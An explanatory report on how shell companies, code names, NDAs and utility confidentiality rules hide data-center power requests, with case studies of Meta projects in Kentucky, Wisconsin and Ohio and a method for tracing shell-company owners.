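# Shell companies, code names and confidentiality rules that obscure data-center grid requests

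## How a data center asks for power, and who sees the request

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data, run online services, or train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. Before building one in the United States, a company has to ask a utility for power and, in most places, a local government for permission to use the land. The application to the utility is called a large-load request when it seeks a new connection of tens of megawatts (MW) or more. The exact threshold varies. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sets it at 75 MW at one site in its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, leaned toward 50 MW in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).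 Thomas and Matevosyan report in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) that by March 2026 the Texas queue held requests for more than 410,000 MW, and that nearly 88% of the projects in it were data centers.

A reader of such a request wants to know the project's size, location, start date, purpose and end user. The end user is the company that will run or rent the computers. It may be different from both the developer who constructs the buildings and the applicant named on the form, and it is usually the hardest of these facts to find out.

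Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on an outside verifier, independent of the host government and the company, to check for undeclared large computing sites. Grid requests would be useful to the verifier because a site that buys its power from the grid has to request it, often years before the computers run. The verifier would have to find any facts missing from the public record some other way.

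### From a land option to a contract

The example here is an imaginary 500 MW campus on farmland in the territory of PJM, a regional grid operator that runs the transmission system across many utilities. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Drew Hawkins equates 300 MW with the power used by roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, so this campus would use as much as about 330,000 homes. The steps in requesting power overlap, and their order varies by place.

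Land usually comes first, because the utility will want proof that the applicant controls a site. An agent offers the owner an option, or a purchase contract that takes effect only if the project goes ahead. The buyer on paper is often a shell company: a company, usually a limited-liability company (LLC), that signs and files in place of an owner it does not name. The agent may also bring a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the signer promises not to reveal what the developer tells them. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reported for NBC News on a Kentucky farmer whose proposed NDA offered limited information about purpose, timeline and size, and no company name. So the landowner knows the place and may learn something about three more facts. The local economic development office is often in the conversation by now too. Developers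 typically approach it while they are still comparing sites, according to a communications consultant to the industry whom Saxena (2026) quotes in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

A customer first talks with the utility, in what engineers call the pre-application phase, and then submits a form. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from an energy nonprofit, lists what the customer specifies at the outset: location, megawatts, voltage and the desired date of service. Thomas and Matevosyan add technical diagrams and models, a schedule of how the load will grow, and deposits. In regions with a grid operator, the customer and the utility typically also sign an NDA at this point. Utility staff therefore know the project's size, location and service date in some detail, and can generally work out its purpose. Neither list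 includes the end user's name, which a developer still looking for a tenant could not supply.

The utility then studies the load in three rounds. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and timeline. A system impact study simulates how power would flow with the campus connected, identifies the lines and transformers that would overload, and determines what the utility must build. A facilities study turns that into construction drawings. Historically, the grid operator had little involvement in this process. Thomas and Matevosyan describe communication between operators and large customers as still limited, with the operator hearing about the load from the utility when the utility needs transmission upgrades. A grid operator can thus know the size, place and date of a 500 MW campus without having dealt with the company behind it. In New York, by contrast, the operator runs its own impact study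 of any load above 10 MW that connects at 115 kilovolts (kV) or higher, according to National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*.

Customers unsure of costs and timing sometimes submit several applications for a single facility, so even people who can open these files cannot reliably tell from the number of requests how many facilities will be built.

The public may first learn of a data center's request when it requires a transmission upgrade. In PJM's territory, when a transmission owner's local planning shows that a new customer requires new equipment, the owner presents a "Supplemental Project" to an advisory committee, and PJM posts the slides. PJM's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2026), from April, describes a new substation called Simms for a data center campus in King George County, Virginia, with an expected capacity of 296 MW and service requested for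 December 1, 2029. The slide names the electric cooperatives that passed the request along but not the end user. PJM's March slides also leave unnamed a 259.6 MW "data center customer" in Louisa County. A need can come before the committee long before a solution does. PJM's May slides set out a solution for a 300 MW data center in Henrico County, 22 months after the need was first presented.

The Union of Concerned Scientists went through PJM's planning papers to compile tables of the transmission projects that data centers had caused, with megawatts and cost for each. PJM's website lists transmission projects and their main drivers but, as FERC observed, does not appear to separate out the ones that serve large loads.

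Meanwhile the developer needs zoning, and usually wants a tax break. The rezoning application, site plan, development agreement and minutes of the vote are the papers residents are most likely to see. Zoning applies to a specific piece of land, so the project's location is hard to hide at this stage, but its purpose is easier to hide. Officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, approved a development plan and a rezoning without publicly saying that the project was a data center, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). For more than a year they called it "Project Bigfoot". A code name like this replaces the end user's name or the project's purpose in official papers. The end user was Meta, working through a company called Jimnist LLC.

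Secrecy can persist even when a deal goes to a public vote. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, every member of the state-created board that negotiated a data center deal had signed an NDA, Michigan Public reported. The board approved the deal with little discussion at an open meeting in April 2026. The state announced the project in May, and residents had a town hall in June.

The last documents are contracts. Once the studies are complete, the customer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement that fixes the schedule, the technical terms and who pays for what. If the utility also wants a special rate for the campus, or a new power plant to serve it, it generally has to go to the state utility commission, which approves rates, power plants and special contracts. Commission staff can then read the deal. So can intervenors, the people or groups the commission admits as parties to the case,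 though often only under a protective order, which lets them read confidential papers but not publish them. Everyone else gets a copy with passages blacked out. A campus that fits under the utility's existing rates may never have a case of its own, so this chance to see the deal may never arise.

### Three layers of concealment

By the time the contract is signed, a fair number of people know most of the five facts, and many of them have promised to keep quiet. The rules and agreements that keep them quiet fall into three layers.

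Shell companies, code names and NDAs hide the applicant and, above all, the end user. They also hide the project's purpose for as long as official documents can avoid the words "data center", and its size, location and date until zoning or planning documents exist. Companies mostly cite competition as the reason. This secrecy rests largely on private agreements, but some of them also affect how governments apply public-records law. Kainz obtained NDAs that require local governments to disclose as little as the law allows and to warn the company first, so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". The end user's identity can become public in two stages. An end user is *named* when a credible public report identifies it, and *confirmed* when the company or an authority does so officially.

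Customer confidentiality refers to the rules and contract clauses under which a utility withholds information about a single customer. They protect the exact number of megawatts the customer has committed to take, the exact start date and schedule, the price, and the end user's name if the end user is itself the utility's customer. Utilities can still publish totals, which are useful for forecasting but nearly useless for finding a particular building. In a February 2026 filing with Virginia's commission, reported by Virginia Business, Dominion put the requests in its queue at about 70,000 MW. About 25,000 MW of that was for facilities it expected to connect by the end of 2031, and the rest had no connection date.

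Critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) is grid engineering data that FERC exempts from public release. Of the five facts, the exemption mainly protects the place in its electrical sense, meaning exactly where and how a site connects to the network. To a lesser extent, it protects the size and date as engineers enter them in their models. It has little bearing on purpose or end user, since engineers can run a power-flow simulation without a tenant's name.

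One layer of secrecy can be removed while others remain. The King George County slide discloses size, place, date and purpose but leaves the applicant's layer intact. Conversely, a leaked memo can name the end user of a project whose power contract remains sealed. Anyone assessing a disclosure rule, or a company's promise of openness, should ask which layer it affects.

### Why power plants are on public lists

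A company that wants to sell power to the grid has much less privacy than one that wants to consume it. FERC's *Large Generator Interconnection Procedures* (2020) contain a section headed "OASIS Posting", which dates back to at least 2004. OASIS is the website system where transmission companies post information about their networks, including lists of generators waiting to connect. Large loads have had no national equivalent.

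Jurisdiction explains part of the difference. A generator that sells wholesale power across state lines falls under FERC, which wrote one standard procedure for connecting such generators. A data center is usually a retail customer, and utilities have each handled retail customers through their own process, under a mix of state and federal rules. There was little pressure to change this because large-load requests used to be rare and geographically scattered, as Thomas and Matevosyan point out.

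Competition probably explains the rest. Many utilities own power plants, so a utility deciding when to connect an independent generator may be dealing with a competitor. A public queue lets that generator check that nobody has jumped ahead. A factory or data center asking for power, by contrast, looked like a customer the utility was glad to have. Some developers no longer see it that way. According to Utility Dive, PowerHouse Hillwood, a data center joint venture, has argued that FERC's rules against anti-competitive conduct protect generators and that nothing similar yet protects large loads.

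The old reasoning has also weakened because large loads now compete for the same grid capacity and can push costs onto other customers. In June 2026 FERC directed PJM and its transmission owners either to justify not having a searchable public list of the upgrades that large loads require or to explain how they would fix that. The list FERC outlined would show total proposed load by zone, the planned upgrades and their estimated cost, but it would not require customers' names.

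### How common the secrecy is

The evidence on prevalence comes from four counts, all made in 2025 or early 2026. None used a random sample.

The best-designed survey of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) covers Virginia. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent public-records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found at least one NDA in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Because they sought records from the whole state, they had little room to cherry-pick. An earlier regional round of requests, which FXBG Advance covered in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, had turned up copies of the agreements themselves, which are better evidence than officials' recollections.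 Bonds told Kainz that the result was most likely an undercount, since some governments may define their records in ways that exclude NDAs.

Wisconsin Watch and Michigan Public later misreported this figure as 25 of 31 data center projects. The study counted localities, so a county with ten projects and a single NDA would count once. Four in five Virginia localities with data centers had signed an NDA at some point, but the share of projects under one could be a good deal lower.

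Kainz's own, broader review for NBC News covered more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. She doesn't give an exact count or explain how she chose the proposals. Reporters tend to hear about projects that residents already oppose, and secrecy is one reason residents oppose them, so her review may well overstate how common these practices are.

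In Minnesota, the Star Tribune asked every city with a known data center proposal whether anyone in its government had signed an NDA. Only four of the 12 cities never had. Because the survey covered only known proposals, it could not include any that were still fully hidden in December 2025. Wisconsin Watch looked at the seven largest projects in its state in January 2026 and found NDAs in four. With only seven projects, one more or one fewer with an NDA would change the share by 14 percentage points.

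The more serious problem is that a project can be public despite an NDA or secret without one. Janesville, Wisconsin, announced that developers had approached it about a data center, then signed its NDA two months later. Becker, Minnesota, signed one with Microsoft, which then bought land under its own name. DeForest, Wisconsin, had no NDA, yet village staff were discussing strategy with the developer seven months before the public heard of the project. All four counts also concern only what local governments signed. They provide little information about utilities' customer confidentiality and none about CEII, so they measure only part of one layer of confidentiality.

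With those cautions, the counts all suggest that NDAs are common in this business but not universal. Projects can proceed without them. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign one, but the developer kept talking to the city, which has since given the data center preliminary approval. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana used none for a $10 billion project and posted the signed deal on its website.

The figures may also be going out of date. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon and OpenAI made similar statements in October and November. Saxena notes that these pledges do not always cover partners and contractors, and one OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A new survey might find fewer NDAs in technology companies' own names but about as many signed by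 the developers who build for them.

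## Mason County, Kentucky: a 2.2-gigawatt request visible long before its owner was named

Mason County, on the Ohio River in northeastern Kentucky, has about 17,000 residents and a large coal-fired power plant, Spurlock Station. The plant belongs to East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC), a nonprofit that supplies electricity to 16 local cooperatives. From February 2025, anyone could read online that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts of power in the county. Officials did not name the customer until October 2026, when the county approved a tax deal with Meta.

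### Land offers without a buyer's name

Tim Grosser, a doctor who raises cattle on 250 acres outside Maysville, told the local Ledger Independent that Owen McNeill first called about the farm in November 2024. McNeill is the county's judge-executive, the elected head of county government. He wanted the land for an "industrial development", and the opening offer was $15,000 an acre. Grosser kept refusing. In March 2025, he and his son Andy met with a state official, a representative of the buyer, and Tyler McHugh, who runs the local industrial development authority. The representative said he was from Chicago but would not name his company.

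By then the offer had reached $35,000 an acre, according to *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom* (Niemeyer, 2025). The Grossers declined it, and they also declined to sign the NDA required to learn more about the project. They thought it might be an aluminum plant.

By July, county officials had approached at least seven residents across a 5,000-acre area, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land*, an excerpt from a Courier-Journal report. Some signed purchase options, and Grosser alleged that the checks came from the industrial development authority. If so, a public body was standing in for the buyer, as a shell company usually does, and a search of company registrations would not have led to Meta.

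### What the cooperative had to publish

The original filing is a single slide in *EKPC Supplemental Projects* (2025), which PJM posted on its website on February 20 for a committee meeting on March 4. In it, EKPC reported that a new customer had requested transmission service in Mason County. The customer wanted 110 MW by December 2026, 530 MW by February 2028, 850 MW by August 2028 and 2,200 MW by January 2031.

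EKPC had to file the slide because it belongs to PJM, where utilities present such local projects under a procedure called Attachment M-3. PJM Transmission Owners (2020) describe this as an "open and transparent" planning process, and it follows from FERC's Order No. 890, which requires utilities to plan transmission openly. The utility must post each need at least 10 days before a meeting and take comments for 10 days afterward. It then posts its proposed solution on the same terms. EKPC posted this need 12 days before the meeting. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that reference numbers consist of the utility, the year and a serial number, so EKPC-2025-001 was the cooperative's first such need of 2025.

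A smaller data center that existing lines could serve might never have appeared on a slide. Utilities also differ in how much they disclose on these slides. Dominion's slides for Virginia label such customers as data centers, while EKPC gave only "Customer Service" as the reason for the project.

A longer set of slides followed on April 25 for a meeting on May 6. This second *EKPC Supplemental Projects* (2025) described how EKPC would connect the customer.

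| Fact | Posted February 20, 2025 | Posted April 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,200 MW, reached in four steps | The same |
| Place | Mason County | A site about 1.5 miles from an existing high-voltage line, with new lines of about 4 miles from Spurlock Station and 11 miles from the Stuart substation |
| Start date | December 2026 for the first 110 MW | The same, with a temporary connection due on December 19, 2026 |
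| Purpose | Not given | Not given |
| End user | "A new customer" | Not given |

The April slides revealed much more about the location than the county's name had. A transmission line is at least as long as the straight distance between its ends, so the site had to be within about 4 miles of Spurlock and 11 miles of Stuart. It also had to be close to a line visible from the road. With a map, a reader could have narrowed the search to a small part of the county. The slides also showed that the customer was to pay the whole estimated transmission cost of $566.35 million, which suggested it was wealthy.

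Both filings show that the customer asked for 850 MW by August 2028 and would not reach the full 2,200 MW until January 2031. *Mason County official says data center could bring 400 jobs averaging $80,000* (McGary, 2025) wrongly put the request at 2.2 gigawatts by 2028. The mistake may come from the construction schedule, since EKPC expected to finish the last phase of the transmission work on September 1, 2028, more than two years before the customer planned to use the lines fully.

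Residents found the request in May 2025, at least ten weeks after it became public, by what Forward Kentucky's excerpt describes as "scouring through online public records". They could see that the project would nearly double EKPC's generating capacity, but not what it was. People had guessed at a solar farm, a prison and a landfill. The residents compared the filing with hints officials had let slip, such as the project's need for large amounts of water, and concluded over the summer that it was a data center.

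On April 30, five days after the second set of slides appeared, East Kentucky Power Cooperative (2025) asked the state utility commission to approve a new rate for data centers. The timing suggested a connection to the Mason County request but was far from proof of one, because EKPC later said that it had received dozens of inquiries from data center developers over several years.

### Officials confirm a data center, but not whose

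On July 15 a resident named Max Moran asked the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, whether its members had signed NDAs. McNeill and two commissioners said they had, and a third commissioner said she had not. The county attorney, John Estill, defended the practice, saying businesses would otherwise refuse to talk to the county.

On August 13 McHugh told the same body that a technology company was planning a campus of single-story data center buildings. He said the company was the end user and "not a speculative developer". The project's purpose was now official, and the public knew the main facts at least roughly, except for the company's name.

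### Guessing the company from its Fortune rank

Officials gave clues to the company's identity. McHugh called it a "Fortune 100 technology company" on August 13. About a week later, McGary reported that McHugh had called it a Fortune 20 tech company. McNeill, explaining to Niemeyer why he had signed an NDA, referred to "global, top 10 companies" with hundreds of thousands of employees. In December, EKPC spokesman Nick Comer also called the company "Fortune 100" and said it had a well-known brand name.

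The "Fortune 100" are the hundred American companies with the highest annual revenue, as ranked by *Fortune* magazine, and most are banks, insurers, retailers, manufacturers and oil companies. McHugh also said that the company was in technology, that it owned and operated large campuses around the world, and that it would use this one itself. That leaves about half a dozen candidates: Amazon, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and, less plausibly, Oracle.

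"Fortune 20" narrows the list to Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, which were all in the top 20 of the 2025 ranking. A careful reader who took the label literally would have ruled out Meta, the correct answer, because it ranked 22nd, and would have become more confident in the other four.

McNeill's remark was no more reliable. Meta had fewer than 80,000 employees at the time, although he may have been describing such companies in general. "Top 10" fits Meta by stock market value but not by revenue. McNeill also told the Ledger Independent that he had visited a Google campus in Lancaster, Ohio, which a reader could easily have taken as another clue.

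The "Fortune 100" label deserves more weight than "Fortune 20". It appears in direct quotations from McHugh, and EKPC repeated it after its senior managers had met the company's. "Fortune 20" comes from a reporter's paraphrase, and either McHugh or the reporter may have been rounding. Both labels also came from McHugh within days of each other, so they are hardly independent evidence. If "Fortune 20" means roughly the top 20, it leaves five plausible companies, including Meta, and no way to choose among them.

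McHugh had offered a more useful detail in August, when he said the company ran an annual grants program for schools and nonprofits wherever it operated. A reader could have compared that with the programs each candidate company advertised. A close match would have been a lead to check against other evidence, such as land or company records, but not enough to identify the end user.

### Why the public-records requests failed

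Some residents and reporters requested records under Kentucky's Open Records Act, which makes government records public unless an exemption applies. Mason County's officials relied on KRS 61.878(1)(d), which exempts records about the prospective location of a business if its interest in locating or expanding in Kentucky has not been publicly disclosed. The exemption does not cover applications for the permits or licenses a business needs, although a separate exemption may protect trade secrets in them. A requester can appeal a refusal to the state attorney general, and then to a court.

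Jennifer Setty-Botkin made the first records request. On August 21, 2025, she asked McNeill and the development authority for all their records on the project since January 2020, including agreements, correspondence, impact studies and discussions of tax incentives. They agreed to provide Fiscal Court minutes and withheld the rest. She argued that officials had already disclosed the project by talking about it in public. The Kentucky Attorney General's office disagreed in *25-ORD-265* (2025), issued on September 19. It reasoned that officials had spoken only of an unidentified business, which did not disclose any particular business's interest in Kentucky.

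NBC News asked for much less in its September 1 request to the City of Maysville. It sought any NDA about the project signed by city officials, staff, residents or consultants, and any assessment of the project's water and energy use that the city had prepared or received. The city refused both, quoting the exemption. The request led to the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-332* (2025).

The attorney general found that the city had broken the law twice. The city admitted only on appeal that it had no assessments of how much water or power the project would use, although the Act required it to say so in its first reply. It had also quoted the exemption without explaining how it applied to the NDAs. NBC received no documents as a result of either finding.

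The city won on the NDAs themselves. NBC had suggested releasing them with the company's name blacked out, which would have protected what the city said the agreements were mainly meant to hide. The attorney general rejected this because he read the exemption as covering the entire records, not just the identity of the business. That left no part of the NDAs that the city had to release.

That reading follows the statute's wording closely, but it gives the company a lot of control. The public cannot see the NDA while the company's name is secret, and the NDA itself keeps the name secret. Residents could not find out how long the agreements lasted or whether they required officials to warn the company about records requests, as some NDAs that Kainz obtained elsewhere do. Records requests like the ones Bonds and Newby sent in Virginia could also undercount NDAs in Kentucky, because they could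 miss every project whose company had not yet come forward.

Neither decision mentions the PJM slides. The slides probably would not have changed the result, since their phrase "a new customer" identifies a business no better than McHugh's statements did. A credible news report naming Meta would have given requesters a stronger argument, because the exemption depends on whether there has been public disclosure. The decisions do not settle whether disclosure by someone other than the company would be enough.

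### A data-center rate, but no public contract

The power contract might also have named the customer. Under the data-center rate that the Kentucky Public Service Commission approved for EKPC on October 30, 2025, each data center must negotiate a special contract, which the commission must approve. The rate, set out in the commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Inc.*, applies to data centers with a peak demand of at least 15 MW and a load factor (average use as a share of peak) of at least 60%. Above 250 MW, roughly the output of one gas turbine, specific power plants must be committed to serving the customer.

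Such a contract may cover the service location, the megawatts and the schedule for increasing them, so it could give firm figures for much of what the slides had only outlined. It may also include confidentiality obligations. Three Kentucky advocacy groups objected that individually negotiated contracts would lack robust public review. EKPC told the county's planning commission on December 9 that it had not yet filed a contract for any prospective data center, so the public and intervenors had no filed contract to read.

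The Sierra Club raised the issue again in a separate case about the long-range plan of East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC), arguing that the public might not learn of a data center until the commission had approved a finished contract. EKPC replied in April 2026 that the commission and intervenors would be able to examine each contract, that negotiations were confidential, and that the area could lose the project if a possible location were revealed. The last argument is weak in Mason County's case, because EKPC had itself published the county and the approximate site a year earlier and the company behind the project had not left.

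The same filing shows that EKPC leaves data centers out of its load forecast, because including one would oblige it to keep building power plants for a customer that might never arrive. This is a reasonable way to protect other customers from the cost, but it means that anyone searching utilities' forecasts for large computing sites can miss them. EKPC's forecast did not include the 2,200 MW it had reported to PJM.

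### Rezoning before the name

Local officials had conceded in 25-ORD-265 that an application for a zoning change would have to be public. But McNeill had told Niemeyer in August that the developer could present its plans to zoning officials without naming the company, and the process went much as he described. WEKU's *Mason County officials approve ordinance* (2026) reported that in late February 2026 the Fiscal Court approved an ordinance that opened the way for a 2,000-acre data center by an undisclosed company. The public did know the company's lawyer, Tanner Nichols of Frost Brown Todd, who chose the speakers to argue for data centers before the court, according to the Ledger Independent.

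The zoning request became public in March, according to the Ledger Independent headline *Zoning request made public for hyperscale data center project in Mason County*. On March 11, WEKU (2026) reported that local officials and the utility had signed NDAs and would not discuss the proposal publicly. A residents' group, We Are Mason County, sued the county and its planning commission over the zoning plan that month. Officials gave final approval to rezoning 28 properties on May 22, when the company was still undisclosed, according to *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (Snyder, 2026). The permit limit in Kentucky's exemption had made the application public but had not forced the end user to identify itself.

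The owner's name became public when the Fiscal Court voted unanimously on October 13, 2026 for a package of financial agreements with Meta, according to Baxtel's *Mason County Data Center*, a page in an industry directory. The vote came almost 20 months after PJM had posted the request and nearly five months after the final rezoning vote. Meta may not have had to disclose its name even then, since it could perhaps have signed through a shell company, as it had worked through Jimnist LLC in Minnesota.

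Bailey (2026) describes the deal in *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks*, written for the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group critical of such incentives. The county will formally buy the buildings and equipment and lease them back to Meta, which exempts them from local property tax for 40 years. Meta will make smaller payments in return. Bailey estimates that the first building alone will cost the county and its schools a net total of about $50 million a year. Residents had argued for more than a year about whether to accept a data center, without knowing which company would receive the tax break.

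The project's size remains uncertain even though the company has been confirmed. EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026) puts the first phase at 396 MW, less than a fifth of the original request, on about 2,900 acres. Bailey notes that the agreement allows up to six data centers. If the first phase is one building and five more of the same size follow, the campus would need about 2,380 MW, close to the 2,200 MW that EKPC's unnamed customer requested in February 2025.

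## Wisconsin and Ohio: shell companies traced to Meta

In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, and Piqua, Ohio, Meta used shell companies that left paperwork in several states. In Piqua, that paperwork identified Meta months before the city did. In Beaver Dam, an anonymous source identified Meta before the paperwork did. Company registrations in Mason County probably contained no link to Meta.

### How an LLC hides its owner

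The founders of an LLC can create it with a short filing in any state, even one where it won't do business. Many choose Delaware. The certificate of formation there must list the LLC's name, registered office, and registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. The certificate does not have to name an owner or manager, and Delaware LLCs do not file annual reports. A private operating agreement sets out who owns the company.

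The registered agent is often a firm that does this work for many clients, such as Corporation Service Company (CSC), based in Delaware. Looking up a Delaware LLC therefore tends to lead only to the agent's office.

Records in other states can still help trace an LLC, because it generally has to register wherever it does business. Wisconsin would list a Delaware LLC as "foreign," meaning only that it was formed outside Wisconsin. Each state has its own forms, and some states ask for a principal office, a manager or a signature. Quartz lists Nevada and Delaware as states where people can set up a shell company without disclosing its owners or directors. But Nevada does ask LLCs for a yearly list of their managers, which mattered in Piqua.

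Splitting a project among several LLCs makes it harder to follow, because the company named on the deed may not be the one named on the tax agreement. Google was doing this long before the current building boom. In 2019, The Washington Post reported, from records obtained by the advocacy group Partnership for Working Families, that Jet Stream LLC negotiated the land purchase in Midlothian, Texas, while another Google company, Sharka, negotiated the tax break and site plans. In Iowa, Questa LLC handled the land and Gable Corp. handled the development deal.

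The group had sent requests about nine data center sites. Six localities answered, and Google had used shell companies in five of them. The other three did not answer, so the total could be from five to eight. According to VentureBeat, Facebook, as Meta was then called, negotiated for a New Mexico data center in 2016 as Greater Kudu LLC.

Shell companies can also apply for permits and sign power contracts. Quartz notes that Willowbend Capital LLC applied for permits in Arkansas on Google's behalf. Laidley LLC signed Meta's power contract in Louisiana.

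### Beaver Dam: two companies and a leak

Beaver Dam is a city of 16,000 people about an hour northeast of Madison. On December 1, 2023, its economic development corporation signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC. The agreement referred only to a "project" and barred the corporation from disclosing that the project existed, according to Wisconsin Watch.

In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a different company, Degas LLC. In November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. The agendas and minutes of both meetings omitted the words "data center". The November agreement included them, so anyone who obtained it could have learned the project's purpose about three months before the development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025.

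The corporation did not identify the company. The state had also just agreed to incentives for a company that was using an alias and expected to invest $837 million. In April, Bloomberg named Meta in a report that Insurance Journal carried as *Meta Plans Nearly $1 Billion Data Center Project in Wisconsin* (2025). Bloomberg had seen documents on the incentives but relied on one anonymous source for the name. That is fairly thin evidence, though the source was right.

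The official confirmation came on November 12, 2025, when the governor and company leaders announced the project, according to Alliant Energy's *Beaver Dam development* (2025). Meta (2025) called the campus its 30th data center and said it was designed for AI workloads. Wisconsin Watch dates the confirmation to December, apparently based on a later Facebook post.

The public now knew the campus's location, purpose and end user, but not how much power it would draw. In April 2025, Alliant, the local utility, had asked the state utility commission to approve a special rate for the campus. The application did not name Meta, and Alliant had blacked out the expected demand and the length of the contract. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Alliant Energy Proposes Special Electric Rates for Meta’s Data Center* (2026) reported that some interest groups signed confidentiality agreements to read the full version.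 In December, an environmental group that did not have the demand figure sued the commission to get it.

In late February 2026 an administrative law judge, Michael Newmark, objected that the redactions interfered with "the basic functions of open government". Alliant refiled the next day, disclosing a maximum of 220 MW and a 10-year term, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *PSC Requires Alliant Energy to Disclose Data Center Rates* (2026). The size of the Beaver Dam project therefore stayed hidden more than three months longer than the identity of its end user. Alliant's lawyer said that the redactions protected the customer's information and would help the utility in future deals. That is a reasonable case for hiding a price, but it is harder to see how it applies to the megawatts, which Alliant disclosed within a day of the judge's objection.

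Even the refiled application identified the customer as Degas LLC, so someone searching utility filings for Meta's name could have missed the contract. The commission approved the contract in May, according to Insight on Business' *PSC approves one-off data center rate for Alliant*.

### Balloonist reappears in Menomonie

Menomonie, a slightly larger city in western Wisconsin, signed its own NDA with Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later the council amended a land-use ordinance to include data centers in "warehousing". Residents learned why in July 2025, when the City of Menomonie's *Proposed Data Center* (2025) announced that Balloonist might build a data center on farmland outside the city. A council member said only that the council had been told the end user was one of five major technology companies, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *$1.6B data center proposed in Menomonie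 draws strong response from concerned citizens*.

Scherer (2025), in *'Tech Giant' is Considering $1.6 Billion Data Center in Dunn County*, looked up Balloonist in the state's records and found two addresses. One led to CSC, and the other was 103 Foulk Road, Suite 202, in Wilmington, Delaware. Three other data center companies had used the same two addresses: Degas in Beaver Dam, Jimnist in Rosemount, Minnesota, and Goat Systems in Cheyenne, Wyoming. All three turned out to be working for Meta.

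The address match was a good lead, but its strength is hard to judge. Many unrelated businesses use the Foulk Road address. The combination of addresses is more distinctive, but Scherer doesn't say how many companies unrelated to Meta share it. Balloonist's use of a lawyer from Quarles & Brady was weaker evidence. The predevelopment agreement published by Eye on Dunn also directed Balloonist's mail to the firm, but Quarles & Brady advertises relationships with many of the big names in data centers, so its involvement couldn't show whether Meta or a rival was behind Balloonist.

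A much stronger link emerged in January 2026, when Wisconsin Watch reported that Balloonist had also signed the NDA in Beaver Dam, where Meta had confirmed that it was behind the project. Meta was almost certainly behind the project in the other city as well, but this remained unconfirmed. In April 2026, *One Wisconsin City Beat Back a Data Center* (Dhenin, 2026) reported that Balloonist had never disclosed who would operate the site there. The mayor had paused that project in September 2025, and the council was still putting off a vote on data center zoning rules in October 2026, according to Baxtel's *Balloonist*. Meta has little reason to come forward while the project is stalled.

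Local reports, relying on state records, said that Balloonist was formed in January 2024, a month after it signed the Beaver Dam NDA. January is probably when this Delaware company registered in Wisconsin, so the registration date is later than the start of the project.

### Piqua: "1601 Willow Road"

In Piqua, north of Dayton, a Delaware company called J5 LLC proposed a 600-acre data center development under the code name "Project Klondike". City officials had signed an NDA that stopped them from revealing J5's owner. In November 2025 the city commission nevertheless passed an emergency resolution for the project and granted it a tax abatement.

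Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified Meta as the owner in April 2026. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, had found an annual filing by J5's Nevada branch. The filing listed the company's address as "1601 Willow Road" in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters.

The filing also listed David Kling as J5's manager. A 2021 securities filing by Facebook named a David Kling as its vice president, deputy general counsel and secretary. Thousands of companies may use a registered agent's office, but few have any reason to list Meta's headquarters as their address and a Meta lawyer as their manager, so these two details are far better evidence than the shared addresses in Menomonie. A search limited to Ohio, where the project was, or Delaware, where J5 was formed, could easily have missed both.

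Hunterbrook then found that Pamela Gregorski, a senior manager at CSC, had signed J5's registrations in Ohio and Nevada. OpenCorporates, a database of company records, listed her as an officer of 78 companies, and Hunterbrook linked six of them to data centers. Meta was already confirmed as the owner of four: Orla in Indiana, Laidley and Pelican Leap in Louisiana, and Wurldwide in Texas. The fifth was J5. The sixth, Hatchbo LLC, had agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment, and a securities filing described it as an affiliate of a "global technology company". Hunterbrook was right to leave open who owns Hatchbo, because Gregorski's firm has many clients and four confirmed cases are too few to rule out another technology company among them.

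Her name also led to Mount Orab, Ohio, where DB Stu LLC was proposing a data center. Gregorski had incorporated DB Stu on the same day as Balloonist. DB Stu's Ohio filings listed Toreak Acquisition Corp., which also appears in the papers of Pelican Leap and Laidley. DB Stu's NDA was nearly identical to J5's.

Around June, the Dayton television station WHIO was still reporting that, because of the NDA, it did not know which company was behind the Piqua project. The city first acknowledged Meta's involvement in August 2026, when the company pledged $8 million for emergency services, WHIO reported. Hunterbrook's article had identified Meta about four months earlier, but the tax abatement was already five months old when the article came out.

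### How to trace a shell company

A search begins with the name of an LLC on a deed, a council agenda or a permit application. In Mount Orab, for instance, Brown County Press found DB Stu on the deeds to the site. The company's registration in the project's state should give its home state and agent, and perhaps a principal office or the person who signed. The next step is to look up the same name in every other state, as Hunterbrook's Nevada discovery shows. The searcher can then look for other companies with the same people or addresses and check whether anyone has confirmed who owns them.

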